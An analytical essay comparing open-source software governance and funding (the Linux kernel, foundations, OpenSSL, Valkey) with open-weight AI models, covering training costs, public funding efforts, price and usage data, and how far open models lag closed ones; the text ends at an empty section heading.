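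Cursor's Composer 2 is the closest thing to a successful fork of a large model. Cursor already had many programmers using its product, which helped because their requests and corrections show what a coding model gets wrong. Tan and colleagues argue that most outsiders lack this kind of data, since each company keeps what it learns from its own users. Cursor also kept its improved weights private, so nobody else can build on Composer 2 the way Google can use Amazon's improvements to Valkey.

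### The cost of the next version

Keeping up a fork of a large program costs a few million dollars a year. The Document Foundation spent €1,457,343 in 2025, according to *A year of strong growth in income*. That excludes the 58 programmers whom companies pay. If they all worked on LibreOffice full time at €100,000 each, they would bring the total to about €7.3 million. Valkey's 52 regular contributors would cost $13 million a year at $250,000 each, but many of them presumably have other duties.

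The last stage of training a model can look cheap beside this. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 5.25 million hours, or about $13 million at $2.50 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million on the same assumptions.

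But the final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models used only a minority of this. The rest went on other work, such as experiments, some of which failed. A developer also has to pay researchers, collect data and train the model further on difficult tasks. Outsiders who have only the weights don't know which experiments failed, so they may have to repeat many of them.

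Producing a leading model might cost a round $1 billion, which is low compared with the "billions" that Amazon's Matt Garman mentioned. That is more than seventy times the generous estimate for a year of Valkey. The 50 companies in the earlier example would each have to contribute $20 million instead of $100,000. They would also have to agree on what to train, and could not be sure the result would be good. A group with that much money might not start from Kimi's weights.

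The group would soon have to pay again. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 the following January and K3 in July 2026, so K2 and K2.5 were each its newest model for about six months. According to RedMonk, new closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI made AI much more useful for practical work in November 2025, and open-weight models reached that level between April and August 2026, depending on how one defines it. Someone who had obtained the best November model and kept using it unchanged would have had little advantage over open-weight models after about nine months.

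Software ages too, but its users can update it one piece at a time. A programmer can add support for a new file format to LibreOffice without rewriting the spreadsheet. Users of an old model have no comparable way to make it as capable as a new one.

### Who can still leave

A model that is no longer updated does not get worse at the work it already does. RedMonk suggests judging open models by whether they are good enough for a task rather than whether they match the best closed ones. A hospital that uses a model to summarise records may be content with the same one for years. For such users, released weights offer almost everything a software fork would, without the cost of a maintenance team.

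Companies like Cursor also keep much of the threat of carrying on without the developer of their base model. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, Cursor could apply its data and training methods to a base model from Z.ai or Alibaba. It would have to repeat the training, which costs money but is much easier than producing its own base model.

The threat of a fork is weakest when it comes from customers who need the newest model, such as a software company whose rivals will use the best one available. They can refuse to buy the next Kimi, but they cannot continue Kimi without Moonshot the way Amazon and its partners continued Redis. Even if Moonshot published its training data and code, somebody would still have to pay for the next version.

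Competition from other developers' models protects these customers, and the companies that host Kimi, more than any fork could. But that protection lasts only while those developers keep publishing competitive weights. Valkey's users can carry on even if every database company closes its code, whereas if the leading model developers all stopped releasing weights, their customers would keep the files they had but would have to buy access to better models on the developers' terms.

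## Who pays for shared projects and who runs them

Customers who don't want to depend on one developer's terms could, in principle, pay for a model together. Rival companies have funded software together for decades. Intel and AMD compete directly in selling processors, yet both pay programmers to work on the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and divides processor time and memory among programs.

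### Who writes the Linux kernel

LWN, a news site for Linux developers, traces changes in the Linux kernel to their authors' employers. *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) counts 14,251 changes in the version released in April 2026, from 2,362 people at 225 known employers. Intel's staff wrote 10.8% of the changes, Google's 7.5%, AMD's 6.6%, Red Hat's 6.5% and Qualcomm's 5.6%. Most of these companies sell chips or rent out servers, and few customers want a server that can't run Linux.

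The five together wrote 37%, and the shares fall quickly after that. The engineering firm BayLibre (2026) ranked 18th among companies in version 7.2, with 199 of 16,418 changes, or about 1.2%.

Volunteers used to write a larger share of the Linux kernel. The Linux Foundation's first report on kernel development, from 2008, found that people working without pay had written 13.9% of the changes since 2005, compared with 11.2% for Red Hat, 8.3% for IBM and 4.1% for Intel. In version 7.0, people with no employer wrote 4.2% of the changes and IBM wrote 1.8%. LWN could not identify the employers behind another 11.7%, so the true share of volunteers may be higher.

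The number of developers contributing to each version of the Linux kernel has grown. Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics* gives 389 for version 2.6.11, from 2005, and 1,150 for version 2.6.30, four years later. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives 3,021 for version 7.3, in October 2026. Former opponents of Linux now contribute too. Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News* reported that a website tracking contributions in the late 2000s listed none from Microsoft. Microsoft's employees later wrote 3% of the changes in version 6.19.

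### How a change gets in

Each part of the kernel has one or more maintainers, experienced developers who decide what goes into it. The usual route is:

1. The author emails the change to a public mailing list.
2. Other developers comment, and the author often has to send several new versions.
3. The maintainer accepts the change, adds a "Signed-off-by" line and puts it into a separate copy of the kernel.
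4. Linus Torvalds collects the accepted changes from the main maintainers and combines them into the next release.

Carter and Hermansen (2026) report in *Celebrating 35 Years of Linux* that Linux receives nearly ten changes an hour and has a release every eight or nine weeks. Torvalds cannot read most of these changes, so he has to rely on the maintainers.

The Linux kernel's maintainers can refuse code even from large companies, as they did with AMD in 2016. AMD wanted to add about 100,000 lines of code for running displays, including a layer that let it share the code with other operating systems. Dave Airlie, a Red Hat employee who maintains the kernel's graphics code, refused because other developers would have had to work around that layer for years. AMD spent much of the next year reworking the code, which entered the kernel at the end of 2017.

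A company can gain influence by employing maintainers. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, compares who wrote the changes in that version with who signed off on changes by other people:

| Employer | Share of changes written | Share of sign-offs on others' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Arm | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| AMD | 4.3% | 6.5% |
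| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Renesas | 5.2% | 1.3% |

Meta therefore has much more say than its own contributions suggest. One Meta employee, Jakub Kicinski, who helps run the networking code, signed off on 991 changes. But the position is his rather than Meta's, and maintainers generally keep their positions when they change jobs. Meta can decide how its maintainers spend their paid hours. It would have more trouble getting them to block a competitor's useful change, because they would have to defend the refusal on a public mailing list, and Torvalds can overrule them.

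### Foundations

Maintainers look after the code, but somebody also has to own the project's name, sign contracts and pay for servers. Companies often leave this to a foundation. The largest, the Linux Foundation, is legally a trade association rather than a charity, which means it serves its members' common interests.

The Linux Foundation's top members have traditionally paid $500,000 a year, and each appoints a director. Members on the next tier pay $100,000 and elect a few directors between them, while hundreds of smaller members pay much less and elect one. The board controls the budget but not which changes go into the kernel. The foundation took in nearly $300 million in 2024 and spent less than 3% of its budget on the kernel. This small share is less of a concern because employers pay most kernel developers directly and the foundation supports hundreds of other projects.

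Google had a commercial reason to give Kubernetes to a foundation. Kubernetes is a program that spreads software across many servers and restarts the parts that fail. When Google published it in 2014, Amazon was far ahead in renting out servers, and customers who ran their software through Kubernetes could move it to another cloud more easily. But other cloud companies had little reason to build services around a program that Google owned, so in July 2015 Google gave it to the new Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. IBM and Red Hat joined at the start, and Microsoft and Amazon followed in 2017. All of them now sell Kubernetes services.

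This foundation separates money from technical decisions. Its top members have paid about $370,000 a year for a seat on the governing board, which handles the budget and marketing. A technical committee decides which projects to accept. Kubernetes contributors elect the project's own seven-member steering committee, and no more than two members may work for the same employer.

Google still employed many of the people who knew the code best, so it kept a good deal of influence, but it gave up the power to take the name away or put later versions under a closed licence. IBM cared about who held this kind of power. It already had every right to use the code of Istio, a networking program it had developed with Google and Lyft, but it complained publicly in 2020 when Google gave the Istio trademark to a new organisation that Google had set up. Google gave Istio to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation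 in 2022.

Critics say the members who pay the Linux Foundation most also steer it. Until January 2016, individuals who paid a small fee could elect two of the foundation's directors. The foundation ended this shortly after Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, said she would stand for election. The conservancy was then funding a lawsuit over the use of Linux code by VMware, a foundation member. The foundation denied any connection. Kernel developers kept one director's seat, which goes to the chair of a technical board they elect.

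The Apache Software Foundation avoids the problem by admitting only individuals as members and giving its sponsors no seats. These rules did not help OpenOffice, whose programmers had mostly left before Apache received it. Even when a project is neutral between companies, sanctions against a country can affect who runs it. In October 2024, Linux kernel leaders removed about a dozen Russian maintainers from their posts because of sanctions.

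Haese and Peukert tested whether companies drive other contributors away. They followed 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub and found that outside contributions rose after a new company began contributing, and stayed higher over the following year. The projects' owners contributed more too. Companies may have picked projects that were about to grow anyway, so the study doesn't prove that they caused the rise, but it makes it unlikely that they usually drive volunteers away. More contributions don't give outsiders more power, and Haese and Peukert warn that a project can still suffer when its main sponsor's interests change.

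### What companies leave unpaid

Intel pays for kernel work partly because nobody else would make Linux run well on Intel's newest chips. OpenSSL, the code that many websites use to encrypt traffic, works equally well for everyone, so each company could leave its maintenance to somebody else.

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL's public code for two years. OpenSSL let one computer test whether its connection to another was still alive by sending a short message and asking for it back. It did not check whether the message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive the letter along with whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

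OpenSSL's fundraising body received about $2,000 a year in donations, and only one developer worked on the code full time. Contracts brought in more money but mostly paid for features that particular customers wanted. Within weeks of the Heartbleed disclosure, thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each promised the Linux Foundation $100,000 a year for three years to support neglected projects. Each company's yearly contribution was less than the cost of one senior engineer. Part of the $3.9 million total paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The Open Source Security Foundation took over this work in 2020 and announced $10 million in new funding a year later.

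In 2024 Tidelift, which sold companies a service that paid maintainers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers and found that 60% were unpaid and about the same share had quit or considered quitting. Tidelift had an interest in that result, but an overworked volunteer was also in charge of XZ, a compression tool into which an attacker put a backdoor the same year. The Linux Foundation, GitHub and Harvard researchers extrapolated from about 500 responses to estimate that organisations put $7.7 billion a year into open source, 86% of it as their employees' time. The two findings are compatible, since employees mostly work on what their employers need.

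AI has added to maintainers' work. Vaughan-Nichols reports that Kicinski's networking team accepted 648 changes for the next release during the 7.3 cycle, and that Kicinski thought a third to a half of them looked like unimportant fixes and cleanups made with AI. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," Kicinski wrote. The team uses several leading models to help with reviews. Version 7.3 had 807 first-time contributors, but newcomers often don't stay to share the work. Corbet found that 36% of the 5,424 people who first contributed to a 5.x version, from 2019 to 2022, never appeared in another release.

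### AI companies share their tools

Companies that compete over models cooperate on the software around them in much the same way. Meta released PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks, in 2017 and gave it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in 2022. The first board members came from Meta, AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The board handles money and the trademark. The project appoints maintainers as individuals, and they decide on the code.

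Smith and colleagues explain that the owner of such a library can shape the default designs and working methods researchers use, and so affect which ideas are easy to try. The foundation reduced Meta's formal power over these choices, although Meta continued to employ many of the maintainers. Governments sometimes pay for tools too. The French state has funded the core developers of scikit-learn, an older machine-learning library with more than 3.5 billion downloads.

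Researchers at Berkeley started vLLM, a program that lets a server run a model for many users at once, in 2023. It joined the PyTorch Foundation in May 2025, and in January 2026 some of its creators founded a company, Inferact, with $150 million from investors. Inferact can sell its own additions, but it doesn't own vLLM, so it can't change the licence and keep the name, as a database company in its position could have done.

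In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block gave projects to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data. O'Reilly calls the foundation "at least a partial guarantee" of the protocol's independence, which seems fair, since the existing maintainers stayed in charge of the technical work. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little by sharing, because such tools complement the models they sell.

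### Who takes part in building a model

Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, looked for cooperation on the models themselves. They took the 250 most downloaded text models on Hugging Face that other people had adapted more than 100 times. Starting from these, they chose projects from different regions and kinds of organisation, and interviewed 17 developers from 14 of them. The projects included Llama, Olmo, a Thai bank's models, the work of the National Library of Norway and a volunteer effort for African languages.

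Research on shared AI projects found people working together on six things: models, data, software, evaluation, computing power and community. A small, selected group usually did the early work, and many more people joined after the release to fine-tune the model, test it or adapt it to their language. Companies ran some projects and loose groups of volunteers ran others, but most had fairly formal rules.

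The researchers picked projects known to involve collaboration, so their sample can't show how common collaboration is. One of them also works at Hugging Face, which developed one of the models. The pattern still matches earlier research they cite, which described the site's users as "nomadic". People join work on a new model and leave for the next one, while kernel developers who stay may work on the same code for decades.

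BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, is the best counterexample. More than 1,000 people from 250 organisations helped to create it. Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French state provided supercomputer time worth an estimated €3 million. The participants divided the work on data, design and testing, but they had to agree on a single training run. A company can rewrite the part of Linux it dislikes and keep the rest, but a BLOOM participant who wanted a different mix of languages would have needed another supercomputer grant to train a new model.

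No shared project like Linux has appeared for AI models, probably mainly because a company that helps pay for a training run does not get a separate part of the model in return. With Linux, Intel can pay for the few thousand lines of code it needs and use them as soon as the maintainers accept them.

### Models that someone else pays for

Foundations, governments and universities have filled some of the gap:

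| Project | Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, from the US non-profit Ai2 | About $2.75 million in computing for the 32-billion-parameter version | Money from the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen; the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years for further open models |
| Apertus, from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | About six million GPU-hours, or $15 million at $2.50 an hour | Swiss public funds |
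| OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and computing centres | €37.4 million | The EU and the participants |
| Current AI, a partnership that came out of the 2025 Paris AI summit | $2.5 billion planned over five years, about $400 million so far | The French government, technology companies and philanthropies |

The first two figures leave out salaries and most failed experiments. Ai2's figure covers 56 days on 1,024 GPUs at $2 an hour each, from the start of training to the finished model. The Swiss team removed from its training data websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use them. Because both projects publish their data and training code, their models suit researchers far better than Kimi K3 does.

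They are less useful to a company that wants the most capable model. The larger version of Apertus, from September 2025, has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as K3. Smith and colleagues note that Ai2's models and others like them get less attention and use than large companies' models. Nvidia's half of the $152 million, much of it in hardware, shows that the independent projects still rely on companies with something to sell.

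Tan and colleagues argue that public money should pay for hosting, further training and data, as well as for training models in the first place, through institutions such as universities, national laboratories and non-profits. Tan works for Current AI and for the Public AI Network, which argues for this kind of spending, and so has a stake in this argument.

Such money can be wasted by splitting it among too many projects, as has happened in Europe. Tan and colleagues describe how separate projects for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian produced working models but divided the public computing time, so none had enough to compete with the leaders. European developers now put more effort into multilingual models. OpenEuroLLM is the largest of these projects, but its whole budget is less than a twentieth of the $1 billion that a leading model might cost.

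O'Reilly reports that Current AI, which has more money, announced AI Potluck in the summer of 2026, a project to assemble a complete AI product from open-source parts. But over five years, Current AI hopes to raise only about half of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024. Public funding makes most sense for things that companies neglect, such as languages with few speakers and models that outsiders can fully inspect. It also gives governments influence over what a model learns, and nobody has yet tested how well a public institution would resist a minister who disliked the model's answers.

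### Recht's "architecture of participation"

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, wants an AI model built more the way people built Linux. *The World Is Something We Make* (Recht, October 2026) calls for a model with open weights, code, data and development process. Recht knew of only two efforts committed to this, Ai2 and Marin, and called them "heroic, but vastly under-resourced". Marin is a Stanford-led project whose contributors propose and review experiments in public, much as programmers review code. Google has given it computing time.

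Recht says such a project needs people, data and computing power. Plenty of people want to help, and existing projects have shown how to collect training data lawfully. For computing power, Recht proposes that participants donate and share machines that would otherwise sit idle. The essay names no budget or funder. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, had made a similar appeal in July. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) called for a research commons with enough resources to work at the frontier.

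O'Reilly coined the phrase "architecture of participation" in 2004, after noticing that an open licence did not guarantee outside help. The Apache web server had a small core to which anyone could attach a new feature without asking, and it attracted many contributors, while OpenOffice, which was one large, tangled program, attracted few. In this respect a model's weights look more like OpenOffice, or worse, since nobody can edit one part and be sure the others still work.

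Sharing idle machines is also hard. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million GPU-hours on the assumptions used earlier for Muse Spark Open. If universities lent their GPUs for eight hours every night, the run would need almost 24,000 GPUs for a year. The GPUs would also have to exchange results constantly, and internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model on machines spread over three continents, but the model had only 10 billion parameters.

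Recht answers that the first model is the hard part. He predicts that once the community had an open model as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it would learn within months to train it a thousand times more efficiently. He cites DAWNBench, a Stanford contest in which teams competed to train models quickly and cheaply. Open competition tends to bring costs down, but a thousandfold saving would also help closed developers, who could apply the same published methods with far more computing power.

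Kelkar replied four days later that people who agree on open weights may want them for different purposes and will have to reconcile those purposes. A researcher may want to understand how models learn, while a start-up may only want cheaper answers than OpenAI's. Kernel developers can avoid many such arguments because Intel's chips and Meta's data centres each get their own code, but people who share a single training run have to settle most of these arguments before it begins.

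Nathan Schneider, who studies cooperatives at the University of Colorado, announced the Inference Cooperative in November in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (2026). He started with inference, a cheaper part of the problem, because its costs rise with use, so members don't have to raise a large sum before they begin. They can share the cost of running models and decide together on issues like privacy and renewable energy, but they still need somebody else to train the models and publish the weights.

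## Who has gained from openness

Companies run a great deal of open source software that they neither wrote nor bought. In a January 2024 Harvard Business School working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software*, the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated its value to companies at $8.8 trillion. The Linux Foundation sponsored the research.

### What the $8.8 trillion measures

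Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, goes through the calculation:

1. The economists took the open-source packages that companies used most at the end of 2020 and estimated what it would cost to write each one again. A standard formula turns the size of a program into programmers' time. The total came to $4.15 billion.
2. They estimated how many companies used each package and multiplied, as if every company had to write its own copy. This gave $8.8 trillion.
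3. They added that to the $3.4 trillion that companies actually spent on software in 2020, and concluded that without open source companies would spend about 3.5 times as much.

The second figure is about 2,100 times the first, so nearly all of it comes from assuming that thousands of companies would each write the same code. Whitacre objects that if open source disappeared, some company would write each package once and sell it to the rest. The paper's appendix gives a figure of $177 million for this case, and Whitacre concludes from it that companies would spend almost nothing extra.

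The $177 million figure is probably too low. It is less than a twentieth of the cost of writing the code once, so it is presumably based on sellers spreading their costs across many buyers and charging each little more than its share. But the owner of the only good encryption library could charge much more.

The $8.8 trillion figure is also less precise than it looks. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, more than $5 trillion of the total comes from code in a single language, Go. Whitacre notes that Go was not among the ten most popular languages on GitHub.

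Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure only the costs that companies avoid, not whether the savings became profits, wages or lower prices. About 3,000 programmers wrote the code behind 96% of the value, but the figure does not reflect what anyone paid them.

### Developers and everyone else

In 2013 the anthropologist Christopher Kelty wrote that "there is no free software", and that the problem it was meant to solve remained. Kelkar builds on this, arguing that the free-software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing programmers. Kelkar does not see this as a betrayal, because the world changed around the movement.

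The right to change source code was useful to early customers who wrote their own programs, but most people who use computers now can't program. Web services widened the gap between people who could use that right and people who couldn't. The anthropology blog Savage Minds' *Free Software and Free Services* (2008) asked what free software could mean once one company owned the servers that millions of people depended on. Running an email website on Linux gives its users no control over it. *Freedoms-for-who, revisited briefly* (2025) calls the four freedoms "extremely developer-focused" and proposes a different list, in which the freedom to modify matters most to developers and other groups have different needs.

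Most of the money from Linux went to companies that built something on top of it. Red Hat, the most successful company to sell Linux, was itself sold for $34 billion in 2019. Amazon and Google's parent company were each worth more than $700 billion at the time, and both ran huge data centres on Linux without paying for a licence. They would probably have become very rich using another operating system too. The comparison therefore shows which companies were in a position to profit from free software, but not how much of their wealth came from it.

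Kelkar's thesis leaves out what people gain indirectly. Someone who has never seen code may pay less for a phone because its maker got Android free, or have a choice of websites because they cost little to start. O'Reilly recalls in *Why open source matters for AI* that in 1995 journalists wondered whether Netscape or Microsoft would control the web, and that neither did. Both wanted to control the server as well as the browser, but anyone could run the free Apache server and add to it.

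*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) likewise credits open source with lowering the cost of entering a market. Even Apple used it to catch up, building the core of macOS on code from Berkeley's Unix and the GNU project. Hoffmann cites a 2021 study by Wright, Nagle and Greenstein, who found that when GitHub activity in a country rose, more technology companies started there the following year. A growing technology industry could cause both, though the study used a statistical method meant to rule that out.

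People who argue about whether openness spreads power often treat three questions as one: whether users pay less, whether more companies can compete, and whether anyone outside the largest companies decides what gets built. Linux lowered costs for users and helped more companies compete. Its effect on who decides what gets built is less clear, because its maintainers could reject AMD's code, but most of them worked for large companies.

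### Why openness may leave power where it is

The best-known case against expecting the same from AI is the *Nature* paper by Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system depends on more than a model. It also takes data, human labour, software frameworks and computing power.
2. The most open projects offer three real benefits. Outsiders can examine the system (transparency), use it for their own purposes (reusability) and build on it (extensibility).
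3. None of these gives outsiders the means to train a large model from scratch or to run one for millions of people. Only organisations with a lot of money can do that, and nearly all of them are companies.
4. Large companies can profit from openness. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, *Open (For Business)*, the three argue that companies use open projects to set standards for everyone else and get free work from outside contributors.
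5. So openness alone does not break up the concentration of power in AI, and talk of openness can make it worse by hiding it.

The word "alone" makes the conclusion hard to dispute, and the third premise has held up well for computing power. Moonshot, for example, had one of the strongest open models but too few machines to serve it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) gives an economic reason. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A file of weights is close to a public good, but a GPU is not, because it can only do so much work at once.

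Training data has become less available since the *Nature* authors first made their case. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models whose developers had disclosed their data and made it available fell from 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

Larger companies have also bought two services through which developers get models. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that in August the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, for $7.5 billion. In September Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the main website for open models. Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a much smaller investment from Nvidia before. The Nvidia purchase fits the fourth premise better than anything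 that had happened by 2024, although Nvidia has good reason to keep the site busy and open, since free models help it sell chips.

### Do users pay less?

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) is the most detailed study of prices. It uses daily price and usage data from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Weighted by use, the average price per million tokens was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or 87% less.

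They attribute this mainly to competition between hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it. But the number of hosts explained only a little of the price differences among open models. Outsiders also don't know what closed models cost to run, so some of the 87% may reflect higher costs rather than higher profits.

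Customers sent about 80% of their tokens to closed models, which earned 96% of the revenue. Open models got between 63% and 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and test scores. An open Qwen model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 got far more traffic.

To estimate what this cost, Nagle and Yue checked each week whether any open model was both cheaper and better on tests than each closed model. Where one was, they calculated what users would have spent if all the closed model's traffic had moved to it. Spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, depending on how they chose the replacement, with a median of 70.6%. They applied the median to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market's spending in 2025, which gave $24.8 billion in missed savings.

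That is a large extrapolation from a service that handled about 1% of the market. Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that it also leaves out the cost of switching. A company may have spent months fitting its software to one model, or want a supplier it can hold responsible when something goes wrong. Nagle says other reasons for avoiding open models are simply mistaken, such as the belief that using one makes a company's data public. Nagle is also the Linux Foundation's chief economist, so he has some interest in finding that companies underrate open models.

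The same paper includes a less quoted estimate of how much more users of open models would have paid if there had been none. If they had moved to cheap closed models, the extra cost across the market would have been only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. This may understate the benefit of open models, because closed developers might charge more for their cheap models if they had no open competitors.

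By 2026 the discount on the best open models relative to the leading closed ones had shrunk. Mozilla puts the best open model in September at 60% of the price of the leading closed one, and 30% of the price of Anthropic's Fable 5. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first increase Mozilla has recorded for an open model. Older capabilities are still getting cheaper quickly. The lowest price for a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly sixtyfold in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. Open weights, better chips and smaller models all contributed to that fall.

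### The lag in months

A lower price is worth more if the cheaper model is nearly as good. Several groups have estimated how long open models take to match the best closed ones:

| Who measured it, and how | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, difficult science questions | First half of 2024 | 27 weeks |
| The same | Second half of 2024 | 17 weeks |
| The same | First half of 2025 | 13 weeks |
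| Epoch AI, an index that combines many tests | Average as of September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of task a model can complete | As of September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| RedMonk, usefulness for practical work | From November 2025 | 5 to 9 months |

Mozilla's figure of a 4.4-month lag between open and closed models uses data from the evaluation group METR, which measures how long tasks would take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, this length doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, meaning closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. Open models were improving faster, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months, but such trends are based on few models, and one strong closed release can widen the gap again.

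The lag also depends on the kind of work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of tasks in a computer terminal, half a point below a closed rival. On professional work such as reports and analysis, Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which means Fable 5 would win about 63% of comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. Developers ran many of these tests on their own models, and they can train models for well-known tests. This may be one reason why RedMonk's judgement about practical work gives the longest lag.

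### How much people use open models

Usage has shifted sharply toward open models since Nagle and Yue finished collecting data. Gillin cites figures from Vercel, which runs a service similar to OpenRouter, showing that open models handled 7% of its tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. On OpenRouter, eight of the ten most used models that August were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts the open share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69% among models it could classify, but gives no clear date.

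The Open Source Initiative wrote in 2026 that open models had 20% of usage and 4% of revenue. Those numbers match Nagle and Yue's averages for the summer of 2025, and at least the usage figure is badly out of date.

OpenRouter and Vercel see only the traffic that passes through them, which excludes ChatGPT subscriptions, companies' direct purchases from Anthropic, and models that people run on their own machines. Their customers have also chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are probably more willing than most to try a cheaper one.

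Token share is also a poor guide to revenue share. If open models still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, their 56% of the tokens would bring in less than a fifth of the revenue.

Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, carried out with the research firm SlashData, avoids some of these problems by asking people what they use. It found 79% using open models and 71% using closed ones, with half using both. But developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into a finished product than a closed one. Mozilla blames poor tools rather than weak models, and only 17% complained about performance. The most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of computing, which better tools would only partly fix.

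Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and its survey gives a student's weekend project the same weight as a bank's call centre. Still, the answers help explain Nagle's puzzle. An open model may be cheaper per token but leave the customer to do work that a closed provider would have done.

### Can more companies compete?

Hugging Face's download records seem, at first sight, to show power spreading widely. Longpre and colleagues examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together made up 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but only a small share by 2025. Over the same period, the share for all companies fell from about 70% to 37%, while the share for individuals with no listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%.

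The turning point was the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, which thousands of people cheaply adapted to particular styles of image. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, this time around DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which together accounted for 14% of downloads in the year to August. The Open Source Initiative notes that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on the site, account for nearly half of all downloads.

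Many of the newcomers don't train their own models. Three groups that repackage other people's models to run on ordinary machines accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. They give users more choice about how to run a model, but they would have little to offer if DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped publishing.

Downloads are also a poor measure of competition because they don't show how much a model is used. A cloud company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, and a hobbyist may download twenty models and use none. Longpre and colleagues, four of whom worked at Hugging Face, reduced this problem by counting one download per user per day and, for most comparisons, only models less than a year old. But the records still mostly cover small models, which never competed with ChatGPT. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth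 the size of Kimi K3.

Openness has let more companies compete to host large models and to build products such as Cursor's, but it has done less to spread the revenue. In one week of September 2025, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models through OpenRouter and $76,000 on DeepSeek's. Every heavily used model in Nagle and Yue's data, open or closed, came from a company rather than a university or volunteers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did become serious competitors to the American developers, which is more than the *Nature* paper might suggest. They released open weights, but they became competitors more by training large models of their own than by using other developers' open weights. They had help from published research and, according to their accusers, from distillation.

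Investors might know whether open models threaten the leaders' profits. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) tracked market prices from 15 trading days before to 15 days after each of 47 releases, 23 open and 24 closed, from late 2022 to 2025. He adjusted for the general trend and for overlapping releases. The yield on 30-year US government bonds, the return buyers get for lending that long, fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones.

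Interest rates may have risen around open releases because open models let many more companies invest in AI, so more of them want to borrow. Investors may instead expect open models to bring faster growth, or a greater risk of disaster. The dates may also have coincided with other news. With only 47 releases, it is hard to tell which explanation is right, and the rise around open releases is the less certain half of the result. Share prices would be better evidence about competition, but they were too noisy. In 2023 and 2024, the big American technology companies' shares did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but over the whole period the difference disappeared or reversed for some of them.

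### Who decides what gets built?

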